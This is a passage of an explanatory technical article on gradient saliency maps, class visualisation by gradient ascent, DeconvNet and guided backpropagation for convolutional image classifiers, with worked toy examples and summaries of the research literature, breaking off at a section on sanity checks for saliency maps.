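# Gradient saliency maps and class visualisation by gradient ascent in convolutional networks

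## What a convolutional classifier computes and what its input gradient is

Gradient saliency maps and class visualisations are two ways of examining an image classifier, a program that takes in a picture and outputs a numerical score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A saliency map is meant to show where in a given photograph the evidence for a class lies. Class visualisation doesn't start from a photograph, but looks for the sort of picture that the classifier scores most highly for a class. Both methods use the derivative of the class score with respect to the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented them together.

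ImageNet is a collection of some 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, as *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. AlexNet, the convolutional network presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), won in 2012. An average of five such networks left the right label out of its top five guesses for 16.4% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Earlier winners had relied on hand-designed image measurements, whereas each AlexNet learned its 60 million weights in training. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained that without a clear understanding of why such networks worked, improving them came down to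 trial and error.

### From pixels to class scores

A program represents an image as an array of numbers. In an ordinary grey image, each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image has three such arrays, for red, green and blue. AlexNet's input was a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. To show how the parts of a network work, we can use a very small one that sorts strips of five grey pixels into two classes, A and B. Our example strip has the values (1, 3, 2, 3, 6).

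The first operation is convolution. A small grid of weights, called a kernel or filter, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The filter (−1, 1) subtracts the left-hand pixel from the right-hand one, so it measures how much the brightness rises from one pixel to the next. Applied to the strip, it gives (2, −1, 1, 3). Photographs need two-dimensional filters. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives the example of a 3×3 kernel sliding over a 4×4 image, where it fits in four places and so produces a 2×2 output. A real layer applies many filters, and each produces its own grid of responses, called a feature map. AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters.

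The network then applies the ReLU, the function max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so (2, −1, 1, 3) becomes (2, 0, 1, 3). The ReLU makes depth worthwhile because, with nothing between them, any number of linear layers multiply out into a single linear layer. Birchfield (2026) works through the algebra for two layers in *Introduction to Computer Vision*.

Max pooling then shrinks the feature map by dividing it into windows and keeping only the largest value in each. With windows of two values, (2, 0, 1, 3) becomes (2, 3). A feature that shifts within its window still produces the same output.

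Last come the fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Suppose that class A has the weights (−1, 2) and class B the weights (3, −1). Then A receives −1×2 + 2×3 = 4, and B receives 3×2 − 1×3 = 3. These numbers are the class scores, also known as logits. A class score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

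$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. Scores of 4 and 3 give softmax probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 104 and 103 would give the same two probabilities.

AlexNet has the same kinds of parts as the toy network, but more of them: five convolutional layers, some followed by pooling, then three fully connected layers, the last of which gives 1,000 class scores. In the toy network, we can tell from the weights what each class responds to. A's score rises when the strip brightens towards its right end and falls when it brightens on the left, and B's does the opposite. AlexNet has 60 million weights, too many to read this way, so we use the gradient instead.

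### The backward pass

The input gradient is the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel value, taken at one image with the network's weights fixed. It has one entry for each pixel value. If an entry is 2, raising that pixel value by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.2. If the entry is negative, raising the pixel value lowers the score.

The chain rule gives all these entries at once, whereas estimating them by changing one pixel at a time would take 150,528 runs of AlexNet per image. When a pixel affects the score through a series of steps, its derivative is the product of the derivatives of those steps. If it has several routes to the score, the products for those routes are added. The fifth pixel of the strip has one route. Raising it by one raises the fourth filter response by one, that response is the largest in the second pooling window, and that window has a weight of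 2 in the score for class A. The derivative is therefore 1 × 1 × 2 = 2.

A backward pass computes the derivatives of the class score with respect to all pixels together. It starts at the class score, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works back through the layers to the input. At each layer, it converts the derivatives with respect to the layer's outputs into derivatives with respect to its inputs, using a rule specific to that type of layer.

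**Fully connected layers.** A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the transpose $W^{\top}$, which is $W$ with its rows and columns exchanged, so each connection uses the same weight in both passes. For class A, the gradient of its score with respect to the two pooled values is therefore A's pair of weights, (−1, 2).

In max pooling, only the largest value in each window affects the output, so its position receives the whole gradient and the other positions receive zero. This requires a record of which position held the largest value in each window. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches, and the usual name is pooling switches. In the strip, the first and fourth responses were the largest in their windows, so the gradient (−1, 2) becomes (−1, 0, 0, 2). *Deep Learning Framework From Scratch Using Numpy* (2020)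 gives an example with eight values in four windows, where four entries of the gradient are zero.

**ReLU.** The function has slope 1 above zero and slope 0 below it. The gradient passes unchanged through every unit whose input was positive on the forward pass and stops at every other unit. The ReLU mask records which is which, and for the responses (2, −1, 1, 3) it is (1, 0, 1, 1). In this example the mask has nothing left to remove, because the pooling switch has already given the second unit a zero. Had a gradient of 7 reached that unit, the mask would have stopped it. (At exactly zero the slope does not exist, and the rule that Simonyan and colleagues state treats it as 0.)

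**Convolution.** A convolution is also a multiplication by a matrix, one that consists mostly of zeros and repeats the same few weights in every row. For the filter (−1, 1) on five pixels the matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the backward pass multiplies by its transpose, as with any linear layer. Dumoulin and Visin write out the matrix for their 3×3 kernel, which has 4 rows and 16 columns; its transpose takes four numbers back to sixteen, one for each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues describe the same operation as a convolution with the flipped kernel. Applied to (−1, 0, 0, 2), the transpose of $C$ gives (1, −1, 0, −2, 2), and that is the input gradient for class A.

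| Stage | Value on the forward pass | Gradient of A's score |
|---|---|---|
| Class score A | 4 | 1 |
| After pooling | 2, 3 | −1, 2 |
| After ReLU | 2, 0, 1, 3 | −1, 0, 0, 2 |
| Filter responses | 2, −1, 1, 3 | −1, 0, 0, 2 |
| Pixels | 1, 3, 2, 3, 6 | 1, −1, 0, −2, 2 |

Training uses the same backward pass, but starts from the loss, a number that measures how far the softmax probabilities are from the correct label. The pass computes the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Each weight is then moved a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process is repeated over many images. Saliency maps and class visualisations are made after training, and the weights stay fixed. The pass starts from a class score and continues one step further, to the pixels. For AlexNet, this gives 150,528 derivatives with respect to the input, instead of 60 million with respect to the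 weights. Any software that can train a network can already run this pass.

### What the gradient describes

For a given image, the ReLU mask and the pooling switches are fixed lists of zeros and ones, and this makes the network much simpler than it looks. One can write the mask as a diagonal matrix $M$ and the switches as a matrix $P$ that picks out the winners. With $x$ for the pixels and $w_c$ for the last layer's weights for class $c$, the toy network and its gradient are

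$$S_c = w_c^{\top} P\,M\,C\,x, \qquad \nabla_x S_c = C^{\top} M\,P^{\top} w_c$$

*Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) derives the corresponding product for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. As long as no unit switches on or off and the maximum in each window stays in the same position, the score is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels, plus a constant if the layers add constants, and the input gradient is the list of weights. For the strip, A's score is $x_1 - x_2 - 2x_4 + 2x_5$, which equals 4.

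The formula stops holding when the image changes enough to alter the mask or the switches. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes the input space as divided into flat-sided regions, each with its own weighted sum. The gradient at an image gives information only about that image's region. For example, the derivative for the strip's third pixel is zero, so a small change to that pixel has no effect. But raising it from 2 to 7 raises the second filter response from −1 to 4. That response becomes the maximum in the first pooling window, and A's score falls from 4 to 2.

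Only $w_c$ in these formulas depends on the class. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) makes the same point about ReLU classifiers in general, that the scores of all classes share one set of regions. For class B, the backward pass starts from (3, −1), uses the same switches, mask and filter, and gives (−3, 3, 0, 1, −1). The third pixel has a derivative of zero for both classes.

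### One gradient, two methods

A saliency map shows the absolute value of the input gradient at each pixel. For class A the strip's map is (1, 1, 0, 2, 2), which is brightest over the last two pixels, where the rise from 3 to 6 contributes most of the score. For class B it is (3, 3, 0, 1, 1), which is brightest over the first two. Computing each map takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

Starting from the softmax probability would have given a different map. With two classes, the gradient of A's probability is the difference between the gradients of the two scores, multiplied by $P_A(1-P_A)$. This is about (0.79, −0.79, 0, −0.59, 0.59). The first two pixels now stand out for class A, largely because B's score depends on them and lowering B's score raises A's probability. Simonyan and colleagues used class scores for their class visualisations because a class's probability can be raised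 just by lowering the scores of other classes. They also tried using the probability, but the pictures were less clear.

A class visualisation uses the gradient over and over. One adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, computes the gradient afresh at the new image, and goes on:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x S_c(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This is gradient ascent, and its use on an input to make a chosen unit respond more strongly goes by the name of activation maximisation, a method that Erhan and colleagues had published in 2009. In practice one starts from a blank or random image, but the strip will do. With a step size of 0.1, the first step for class A changes it to (1.1, 2.9, 2, 2.8, 6.2) and raises the score from 4 to 5. After ten steps the strip is (2, 2, 2, 1, 8) and the score is 14. The rise at the left end has gone, and a steep one has formed at the right,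 which is the pattern that A's weights favour. At this point the first filter response has fallen to zero, its ReLU blocks the gradient, and the gradient becomes (0, 0, 0, −2, 2). From here on each step darkens the fourth pixel and brightens the fifth. The score rises by 0.8 every time, and it goes on rising after the two pixels have left the range of brightness that any photograph can have.

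## How the first saliency maps were computed

The term "saliency map" is older than the method it now names. *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps* (Mørch, Kjems and colleagues, 1995) mapped which parts of a brain scan mattered to a neural network, but it differentiated the network's training error rather than its output. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) differentiated the output, for classifiers of flowers, handwritten digits and chemical compounds. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet and tested whether the maps could locate objects.

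### Removing voxels from brain scans

Mørch and colleagues worked with positron emission tomography (PET), which measures activity in many thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels. They had two sets of 64 scans from eight people, with eight scans per person in each set. In the first set, people moved their eyes at different rates, and a network learned to predict the rate from the scan. In the second, they either rested or did a finger exercise, and the network learned to tell the two states apart. A scan from the first set had 34,863 voxels, excluding empty regions, so the network had over 500 times as many inputs as examples.

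They defined the saliency of a voxel as the change in training error that results from removing it. The word came from work on pruning, where the saliency of a weight is an estimate of how much the error changes if one deletes that weight. Taken literally, the definition requires retraining the network 34,863 times, once without each voxel. Mørch and colleagues argued that they could skip the retraining, because neighbouring voxels are so strongly correlated that losing one of them barely changes the best weights. They then estimated the change in error from derivatives. The network's actual inputs were a small number of weighted sums of voxels (principal components), so removing voxel $i$ means setting its weight $b_{k,i}$ in every sum $k$ to zero. To first order, the training error $E$ then changes by

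$$\delta E_i \approx -\sum_k b_{k,i}\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial b_{k,i}}$$

On three brain slices, this estimate looked almost identical to the change found by zeroing the weights and recomputing the error. When one slice was reduced to nine different resolutions, the estimate was more accurate at those with more voxels.

For the eye movements, the largest cluster of salient voxels lay in the visual cortex, which agreed with other statistical analyses of the same scans. For the finger exercise, the salient area was the primary sensory-motor cortex. Both findings make anatomical sense. But the error $E$ is a sum over the whole training set, so each trained network has only one map, which can't show why the network produced its output for a particular scan.

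### A gradient for each example

Baehrens and colleagues wanted explanations of single cases. Suppose that a classifier sorts examples into two classes, and that $p(x)$ is the probability it gives to the positive class for an example $x$. Their "explanation vector" for the example $x_0$ is the gradient of that probability:

$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\,\big|_{x=x_0}$$

It has one entry for each feature of the example. Each entry measures how quickly the probability changes as that feature changes, just as an entry of the input gradient does for the class score.

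Some classifiers output only a label, which has no useful derivative. For these, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth function to the classifier's labels and differentiated that function instead. One example was a nearest-neighbour classifier that used four measurements to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other iris species. The other two species shared a label, but their explanation vectors pointed in different directions because *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A single ranking of the features over all 150 flowers would have shown only that petal size matters.

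The closest forerunner of an image saliency map was their experiment on handwritten digits. They used a support vector machine, a standard classifier before deep networks, to separate twos from eights in grey images of 16 by 16 pixels. They drew the 256 entries of each explanation vector as a picture, with black for negative values and white for positive ones. For a two, the picture marked the strokes to add to make it an eight, and in some cases also strokes to remove. They then moved each digit in equal steps along its explanation vector, without recomputing the vector. Some twos turned into eights, but some eights never became twos.

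The substitute and the support vector machine disagreed on only 2% of the test digits. This is limited evidence that their derivatives are similar, because two classifiers can agree on labels and still have very different derivatives. Baehrens and colleagues pointed out that their substitute gives identical explanations for any two classifiers that agree on every label.

Their experiment on chemical compounds didn't need a substitute, and its results could be checked against existing knowledge. The data were laboratory results for 6,512 compounds, some of which cause mutations in DNA. Baehrens and colleagues represented each compound as a list of 142 numbers, the counts of various molecular substructures in it. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, which outputs a probability directly, on 2,000 of the compounds and computed explanation vectors for the other 4,512. When they ranked the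 substructures by average gradient, nine of the ten that chemists already knew to promote mutations came near the top. The tenth occurred in very few of the compounds. Five substructures known to counteract mutagenic ones had an average rank of 138 out of 142.

Examining the gradients for individual compounds was also useful for epoxides, substructures with an oxygen atom in a three-membered ring. Their gradients were positive in almost all the compounds that contained them, but just below zero in steroids. Chemists had reported in 1983 that epoxides do not make steroids mutagenic.

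Baehrens and colleagues also described a case in which the gradient fails to identify the feature that separates the classes. In the middle of a cluster of examples, the probability of the predicted class can be at its maximum, where all its first derivatives are zero. Second derivatives can still reveal the feature, but not whether to increase or decrease it. Where the probability is flat over a whole region, the second derivatives are also zero.

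### From a linear model to a map

Simonyan and colleagues began with a model for which the importance of each pixel is easy to read off. If the score of class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixels of an image $I$ plus a constant,

$$S_c(I) = w_c^{\top} I + b_c$$

then the size of each weight in $w_c$ measures how much the score depends on the corresponding pixel. A convolutional network isn't linear, but near a given photograph $I_0$ one can approximate it by a linear function, its first-order Taylor expansion:

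$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}$$

The weights $w$ are the input gradient, so unlike the weights of a linear model they differ from one photograph to the next.

In the classifier of five-pixel strips, the pooling switches had already removed everything that the ReLU mask would have removed. An even smaller network shows the effect of the mask alone. It has four grey pixels, two hidden units and two classes, $a$ and $b$:

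$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4)$$

$$S_a = 2h_1 + h_2, \qquad S_b = h_1 + 3h_2$$

Let the pixels be (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6). The first unit receives 0.5 and passes it on. The second receives 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which its ReLU sets to zero. The scores are $S_a = 1$ and $S_b = 0.5$. The backward pass for class $a$ starts from the weights 2 and 1 on the two hidden units. Multiplying by the ReLU mask (1, 0) keeps the 2 and sets the 1 to zero. The first unit adds $x_1$ and $x_2$ with a weight of one each, so the input gradient is (2, 2, 0, 0).

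The Taylor expansion for this image is $S_a \approx 2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$. Like the formula for the strip, it holds only while the mask stays the same. If the third pixel rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the second unit switches on and the score becomes 1.2, while the expansion still gives 1.

To turn the gradient into a picture, Simonyan and colleagues first took the absolute value of every entry. A colour image has three entries per pixel, for red, green and blue, and of these they kept the largest:

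$$M_{ij} = \max_{k}\,\left|w_{ijk}\right|$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of the pixel and $k$ is the colour channel. A pixel with the derivatives 0.3, −0.8 and 0.1 gets the value 0.8. For an input of AlexNet's size, this reduces 150,528 derivatives to 50,176 values, which one can display as a grey image.

Finally, Simonyan and colleagues computed a saliency map for each of ten overlapping or mirrored sub-images of a photograph and averaged the maps. AlexNet's predictions for each test photograph had been averaged over ten sub-images in the same way. Each map in the paper therefore combines ten backward passes and is probably somewhat smoother than a map from a single pass, since averaging cancels some of the noise.

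Their network resembled AlexNet but was narrower, with 64 filters in its first layer instead of 96. They trained it on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet's 2013 contest. On the validation images, its highest-scoring label was wrong 39.7% of the time, and its five highest-scoring labels left out the right one 17.7% of the time (the top-five error). A single AlexNet had error rates of 40.7% and 18.2%. The network was a respectable classifier for 2013 but not a leading one. The best contest entry, which combined several networks, had a top-five error of 11.2%, according to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*.

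### What the absolute value removes

Without the sign, a map no longer shows whether a pixel would have to get brighter or darker to raise the score. For the strip of five pixels, class A's gradient ended in −2 and 2, because its score rises if the fourth pixel gets darker and the fifth brighter. The map has a 2 for both, so it shows only that these two pixels have the most influence. If another class's gradient ended in 2 and −2 instead, its map would look the same, even though its score would rise if the fourth pixel got brighter and the fifth darker.

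Dropping the sign matters less if the aim is to locate an object. The outlines of a black dog on snow and a white dog on a dark lawn have opposite changes in brightness, but both show where the dog is. With the chemical compounds, dropping the sign would have been a serious loss, because substructures that promote mutations and those that counteract them would both have been marked only as important. Taking the maximum over the colour channels also hides which colour the score is sensitive to and whether the three derivatives at a pixel have the same sign.

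Simonyan and colleagues took a large absolute value to mean that a small change to the pixel would affect the score a lot. They also expected such pixels to lie on the object, but the Taylor expansion gives no reason for this claim. If a network had learned to recognise boats largely by the water around them, its score for "boat" could well be most sensitive to the water. One therefore has to test whether the bright pixels lie on the object.

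### The localisation test

The 2013 contest had a suitable task, in which a program had to name the main object in a photograph and draw a box around it. The program could offer five labels, each with its own box. Its answer counted as correct if one of the five had the right label and a box whose overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

A saliency map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head, so Simonyan and colleagues used colour to find the rest of the object before drawing a box around it. For each of the five highest-scoring classes, they took the brightest 5% of pixels in the saliency map as a sample of the object's colours and the darkest 30% as a sample of the background's. They built a statistical model of the colours in each sample. GraphCut, an existing program, then labelled every pixel in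 the photograph as object or background, choosing the division that best fitted the two models while keeping neighbouring pixels of similar colour together. They drew the box around the largest connected region of object pixels.

The method had an error of 46.4%. Only one other team entered the task, and it won with 29.9%. Its network, described in *OverFeat* (2013), had learned from examples to predict object boundaries. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network only on labels, without object locations. They also compared their result with their entry from the year before (Simonyan, Aytar and colleagues, *OXFORD_VGG @ ILSVRC 2012*), which used object detectors trained on boxes and had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset.

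The localisation error counts wrong labels as well as wrong boxes, and the newer system had a much better classifier, so the comparison with 2012 does not by itself show that saliency maps beat supervised training. ImageNet's published results for 2012 give the older system a top-five classification error of about 27%, against 17.7% for the convolutional network. If each team used the same labels in its localisation and classification entries, one can work out how often the box was right when the label was right.

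| Entry | Boxes used in training | Wrong label | Wrong label or wrong box | Right box, where the label was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps with GraphCut, 2013 | No | 17.7% | 46.4% | 65% |
| The same group's detectors, 2012 | Yes | 27.0% | 50.0% | 68% |
| *OverFeat*, 2013 | Yes | 15.7% | 29.9% | 83% |

By this measure the saliency maps were slightly worse at placing boxes than the 2012 detectors, and the lower overall error came from better labels. The comparison may slightly understate the maps' accuracy, because the photographs that only the better classifier could label may also have been harder to box. The result is still notable because the network came close to a system built for localisation without being trained for it.

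It is harder to tell how much the maps contributed, because Simonyan and colleagues gave no score for boxes drawn from the maps alone, or for GraphCut started from a fixed patch in the middle of the photograph, where the main object often is. The test shows that the brightest pixels fall on the object often enough for a colour segmentation to find the rest of it, but not that the maps trace the object's shape or that every bright pixel belongs to it.

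### The plain gradient in 2026

Researchers still use the input gradient in nearly its original form, often on networks that aren't classifiers. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a robot policy, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They had found that the target object influenced the network's internal state less and less in its last layers. The STAR method carries some of the processing from earlier layers forward into the last ones, and they used the input gradient to check whether this made the robot's movements depend more on the object.

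A movement is a list of numbers, so there was no class score to differentiate. Zhao and colleagues averaged the next few movements into one vector $u$ and measured how far $u$ extends in its own direction, holding that direction fixed during the backward pass. The gradient of this number is, in effect, that of the length of $u$. It is nonzero for pixels that would change the movement's size, but zero for pixels that would change only its direction. Zhao and colleagues then computed the share of the total gradient that fell on the target object's pixels.

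With STAR, the share of the gradient on the right object rose in all five parts of LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. A more direct check measured how much the network's internal state changed when the object was painted over with the image's average colour. The relative change was 0.056 without STAR and 0.087 with it, so the two measurements agree. But the robot did not reliably get better at its tasks. Its success rate rose by 12 percentage points in one part and by less than one in another, and fell slightly in the remaining three.

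Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, explain that the same gradient is equivalent to adjoint sensitivity, which meteorologists have long used to find which features of today's weather a forecast depends on most. They keep the sign of the gradient because it shows whether more moisture in some region would strengthen or weaken a storm.

In this field, unlike in image classification, the gradient can also be compared with a correct answer. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that is a standard example of chaos. They used the equations to calculate how the future state depends on the present one, and compared this with the network's gradient at 500 points. The two agreed best in the unstable region, where small differences grow quickly and the network's forecasts were less accurate.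 In the stable regions, the forecasts were better but the gradients were often wrong. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well without having learned the right dependencies.

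## How DeconvNet and guided backpropagation alter the backward pass

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation carry a signal from a chosen unit back to the pixels, as the ordinary backward pass does, but they treat the ReLUs differently. This produces much cleaner pictures than the plain input gradient, mainly by copying parts of the photograph. Researchers have argued since 2018 about how to test for this copying and what it means for the two methods.

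### DeconvNet

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see what the units in the middle of a network respond to. They ran a photograph through the network, chose one response in a feature map, and set all the other responses in that layer to zero. They then worked back to the pixels with a "deconvolutional network", or DeconvNet, which repeats three steps for each layer:

1. Unpool: put each value back where the pooling switch recorded the maximum, with zeros elsewhere.
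2. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
3. Filter: convolve with the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

They included the second step because the outputs of a ReLU are never negative, so a reconstruction of those outputs shouldn't be negative either.

For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus displayed reconstructions of the nine strongest responses beside the matching image patches. In one case, the reconstructions showed that the feature map was responding to grass in the background of patches that seemed to have nothing else in common. The reconstructions also helped to improve AlexNet. Those from its second layer contained artefacts, which Zeiler and Fergus blamed on the first layer's filters moving four pixels at a time. They reduced the step to two pixels and the filters from 11×11 to 7×7, and the network became more accurate.

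Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure is almost the same as computing a gradient. Let $f$ be the chosen response, $X_n$ the input to layer $n$, and $R_n$ DeconvNet's reconstruction of that input. In a convolutional layer, both computations convolve whatever arrives from above with the flipped kernel. In a max-pooling layer, both follow the pooling switches. Only the ReLU differs:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}}\,\mathbf{1}(X_n > 0), \qquad R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbf{1}(R_{n+1} > 0)$$

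Here $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The gradient follows the ReLU mask, whereas DeconvNet looks only at the sign of the signal coming back. (DeconvNet also starts from the size of the response instead of from 1, but this only rescales the picture.)

### Guided backpropagation

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained a network that shrank its feature maps with convolutions that moved two positions at a time, instead of with pooling layers. Without pooling switches, DeconvNet gave no recognisable picture for the network's higher layers. They reasoned that a unit in a high layer responds to many different patterns, so a reconstruction has to draw on one particular photograph. Pooling switches supply information about the photograph, but the ReLU mask also depends on it, so they combined the mask with DeconvNet's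 rule and called the result guided backpropagation.

If $z$ is the value that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ is the signal that reaches it from above on the way back, the three rules pass on the following:

$$\text{gradient:}\quad \mathbf{1}(z>0)\,R$$

$$\text{DeconvNet:}\quad \mathbf{1}(R>0)\,R$$

$$\text{guided backpropagation:}\quad \mathbf{1}(z>0)\,\mathbf{1}(R>0)\,R$$

Springenberg and colleagues blocked negative signals because these come from units that lower the response under study. They acknowledged that neither altered rule computes a true gradient. To compare the rules, they added max pooling to their network after training, which gave them switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. Guided backpropagation also produced cleaner images than DeconvNet in a network trained with max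 pooling.

The two small networks from the earlier sections show what each rule discards. In the four-pixel network, the score for class $b$ is $h_1 + 3h_2$, so the signals reaching the two ReLUs are 1 and 3. For the pixels (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6), the first unit is on and the second is off. In the five-pixel strip, the signals for class A are (−1, 0, 0, 2).

| Rule | Four pixels, class $b$ | Five-pixel strip, class A |
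|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0, −2, 2) |
| DeconvNet | (1, 1, 3, −3) | (0, 0, 0, −2, 2) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, −2, 2) |

In the four-pixel example, DeconvNet gives its largest values to the third and fourth pixels. A small change to either would not affect the score, because the second unit is off, but DeconvNet's backward rule doesn't depend on whether a unit is on. (The −3 comes from the weights below the last ReLU, where nothing removes negative values.) In the strip, both altered rules lose the first two pixels, where the gradient shows that an increase in brightness lowers A's score.

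### Why the altered rules give crisper pictures

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed the three rules in an untrained network with one convolutional layer of $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that gave the class scores. They drew all the weights independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, so a recognisable picture from this network can't show anything learned.

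A patch of the image is a list $y$ of $p$ pixel values. In the backward pass, each filter $w_i$ that a method uses adds a copy of itself to the saliency map at the patch's position, multiplied by the weight $v_i$ that connects the filter to the class score. The gradient uses every filter that the patch activates, regardless of the sign of $v_i$. Guided backpropagation uses only the activated filters with a positive $v_i$. DeconvNet uses every filter with a positive $v_i$, whether or not the patch activates it.

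Suppose patches have two pixels and the eight filters are (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, −1). The patch (2, 1) activates four of them: (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1). These add up to (3, 1), which points in nearly the same direction as the patch. All eight filters add up to (0, 0), so the sum doesn't reflect the patch if it includes the inactive filters. The sum also may not resemble the patch when the class weights have mixed signs. For example, if the four active filters have weights 1, −1, −1 and 1, their weighted sum is (1, −3).

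Nie and colleagues proved the general version. A random filter is as likely to point one way as another, but the filters that are on all point at least partly in the direction of the patch. Their other components cancel, and counting filters that are off as zero, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbf{1}(w^{\top}y>0)\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

which is the patch itself, rescaled. Whether it survives in the final picture depends on the class weights.

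| Rule | Average class weight | Average filter | With many filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Zero | Along the patch | Noise |
| DeconvNet, no pooling | Positive | Zero | Noise |
| Guided backpropagation | Positive | Along the patch | The patch |

Guided backpropagation thus returns each patch, and if all patches have about the same length $\lVert y\rVert$, the overlapping patches roughly reproduce the original image, whichever class one chooses. For the plain gradient, Nie and colleagues found that the noise statistics retain some information about the image, but far too little to see.

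The number of filters needed for a good copy grows with the size of the patch. For 3×3 filters on a colour image, a patch has 27 values, and about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected layer treats the entire image as one patch, so it needs many more units. In experiments, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat from an untrained convolutional layer with 256 filters, but only noise from a fully connected layer with 4,096 units. On an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, even 70,000 fully connected units gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

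DeconvNet can copy the image too if the network has max pooling. No ReLU output is below zero, so the largest value in a pooling window nearly always belongs to an active unit. The switches send the signal back only to that unit, so they mostly keep it away from inactive units, as the ReLU mask would. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to their random network, DeconvNet produced a recognisable cat instead of noise. This agrees with Springenberg and colleagues' finding that DeconvNet needs switches. But the switches don't match the mask exactly, because a window may hold several active units and only the largest receives the signal. Nie and colleagues thought this might cause the odd textures in DeconvNet pictures.

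### From random to trained networks

Nie and colleagues extended the argument to deeper random networks and confirmed it on an untrained VGG-16, a 16-layer network. Training breaks the assumption of independent Gaussian weights, so they relied on a looser argument for trained networks. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and patches without those patterns activate no filters, so the visualisation is only a partial copy of the image. To explain why the copy doesn't depend on the class, they compared the incoming weights of two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found nearly the same distribution of values. They inferred that all the units in that layer produce almost the same visualisation. This inference is the weakest step in the argument, because two units can have the same distribution of weights in entirely different arrangements.

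Their experiments are better evidence. They loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the rest random. As they added trained convolutional layers, more of the background disappeared from the guided backpropagation picture. Once the convolutional layers had their trained weights, using trained rather than random weights in the fully connected layers made almost no difference. The picture therefore depends on what the convolutional layers learned to respond to, but hardly at all on how the network weighs those responses for different classes.

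They also computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs. The gradient maps for the two classes differed much more than the DeconvNet or guided backpropagation maps did, consistent with Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 findings. In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the other two barely changed.

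Nie and colleagues concluded that the gradient, unlike the altered rules, highlights the pixels that matter for a class. Their results support this only in part, because the gradient maps of the untrained VGG-16 also differed strongly between classes, and those maps are noise according to their own theory. A difference between classes therefore does not show that the maps mark relevant pixels.

### Randomising weights and labels

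A map that stays the same when the network's weights change can't explain what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested maps for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one version, called cascading randomisation, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down to the first, and recomputed the maps at each stage. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. The networks included Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

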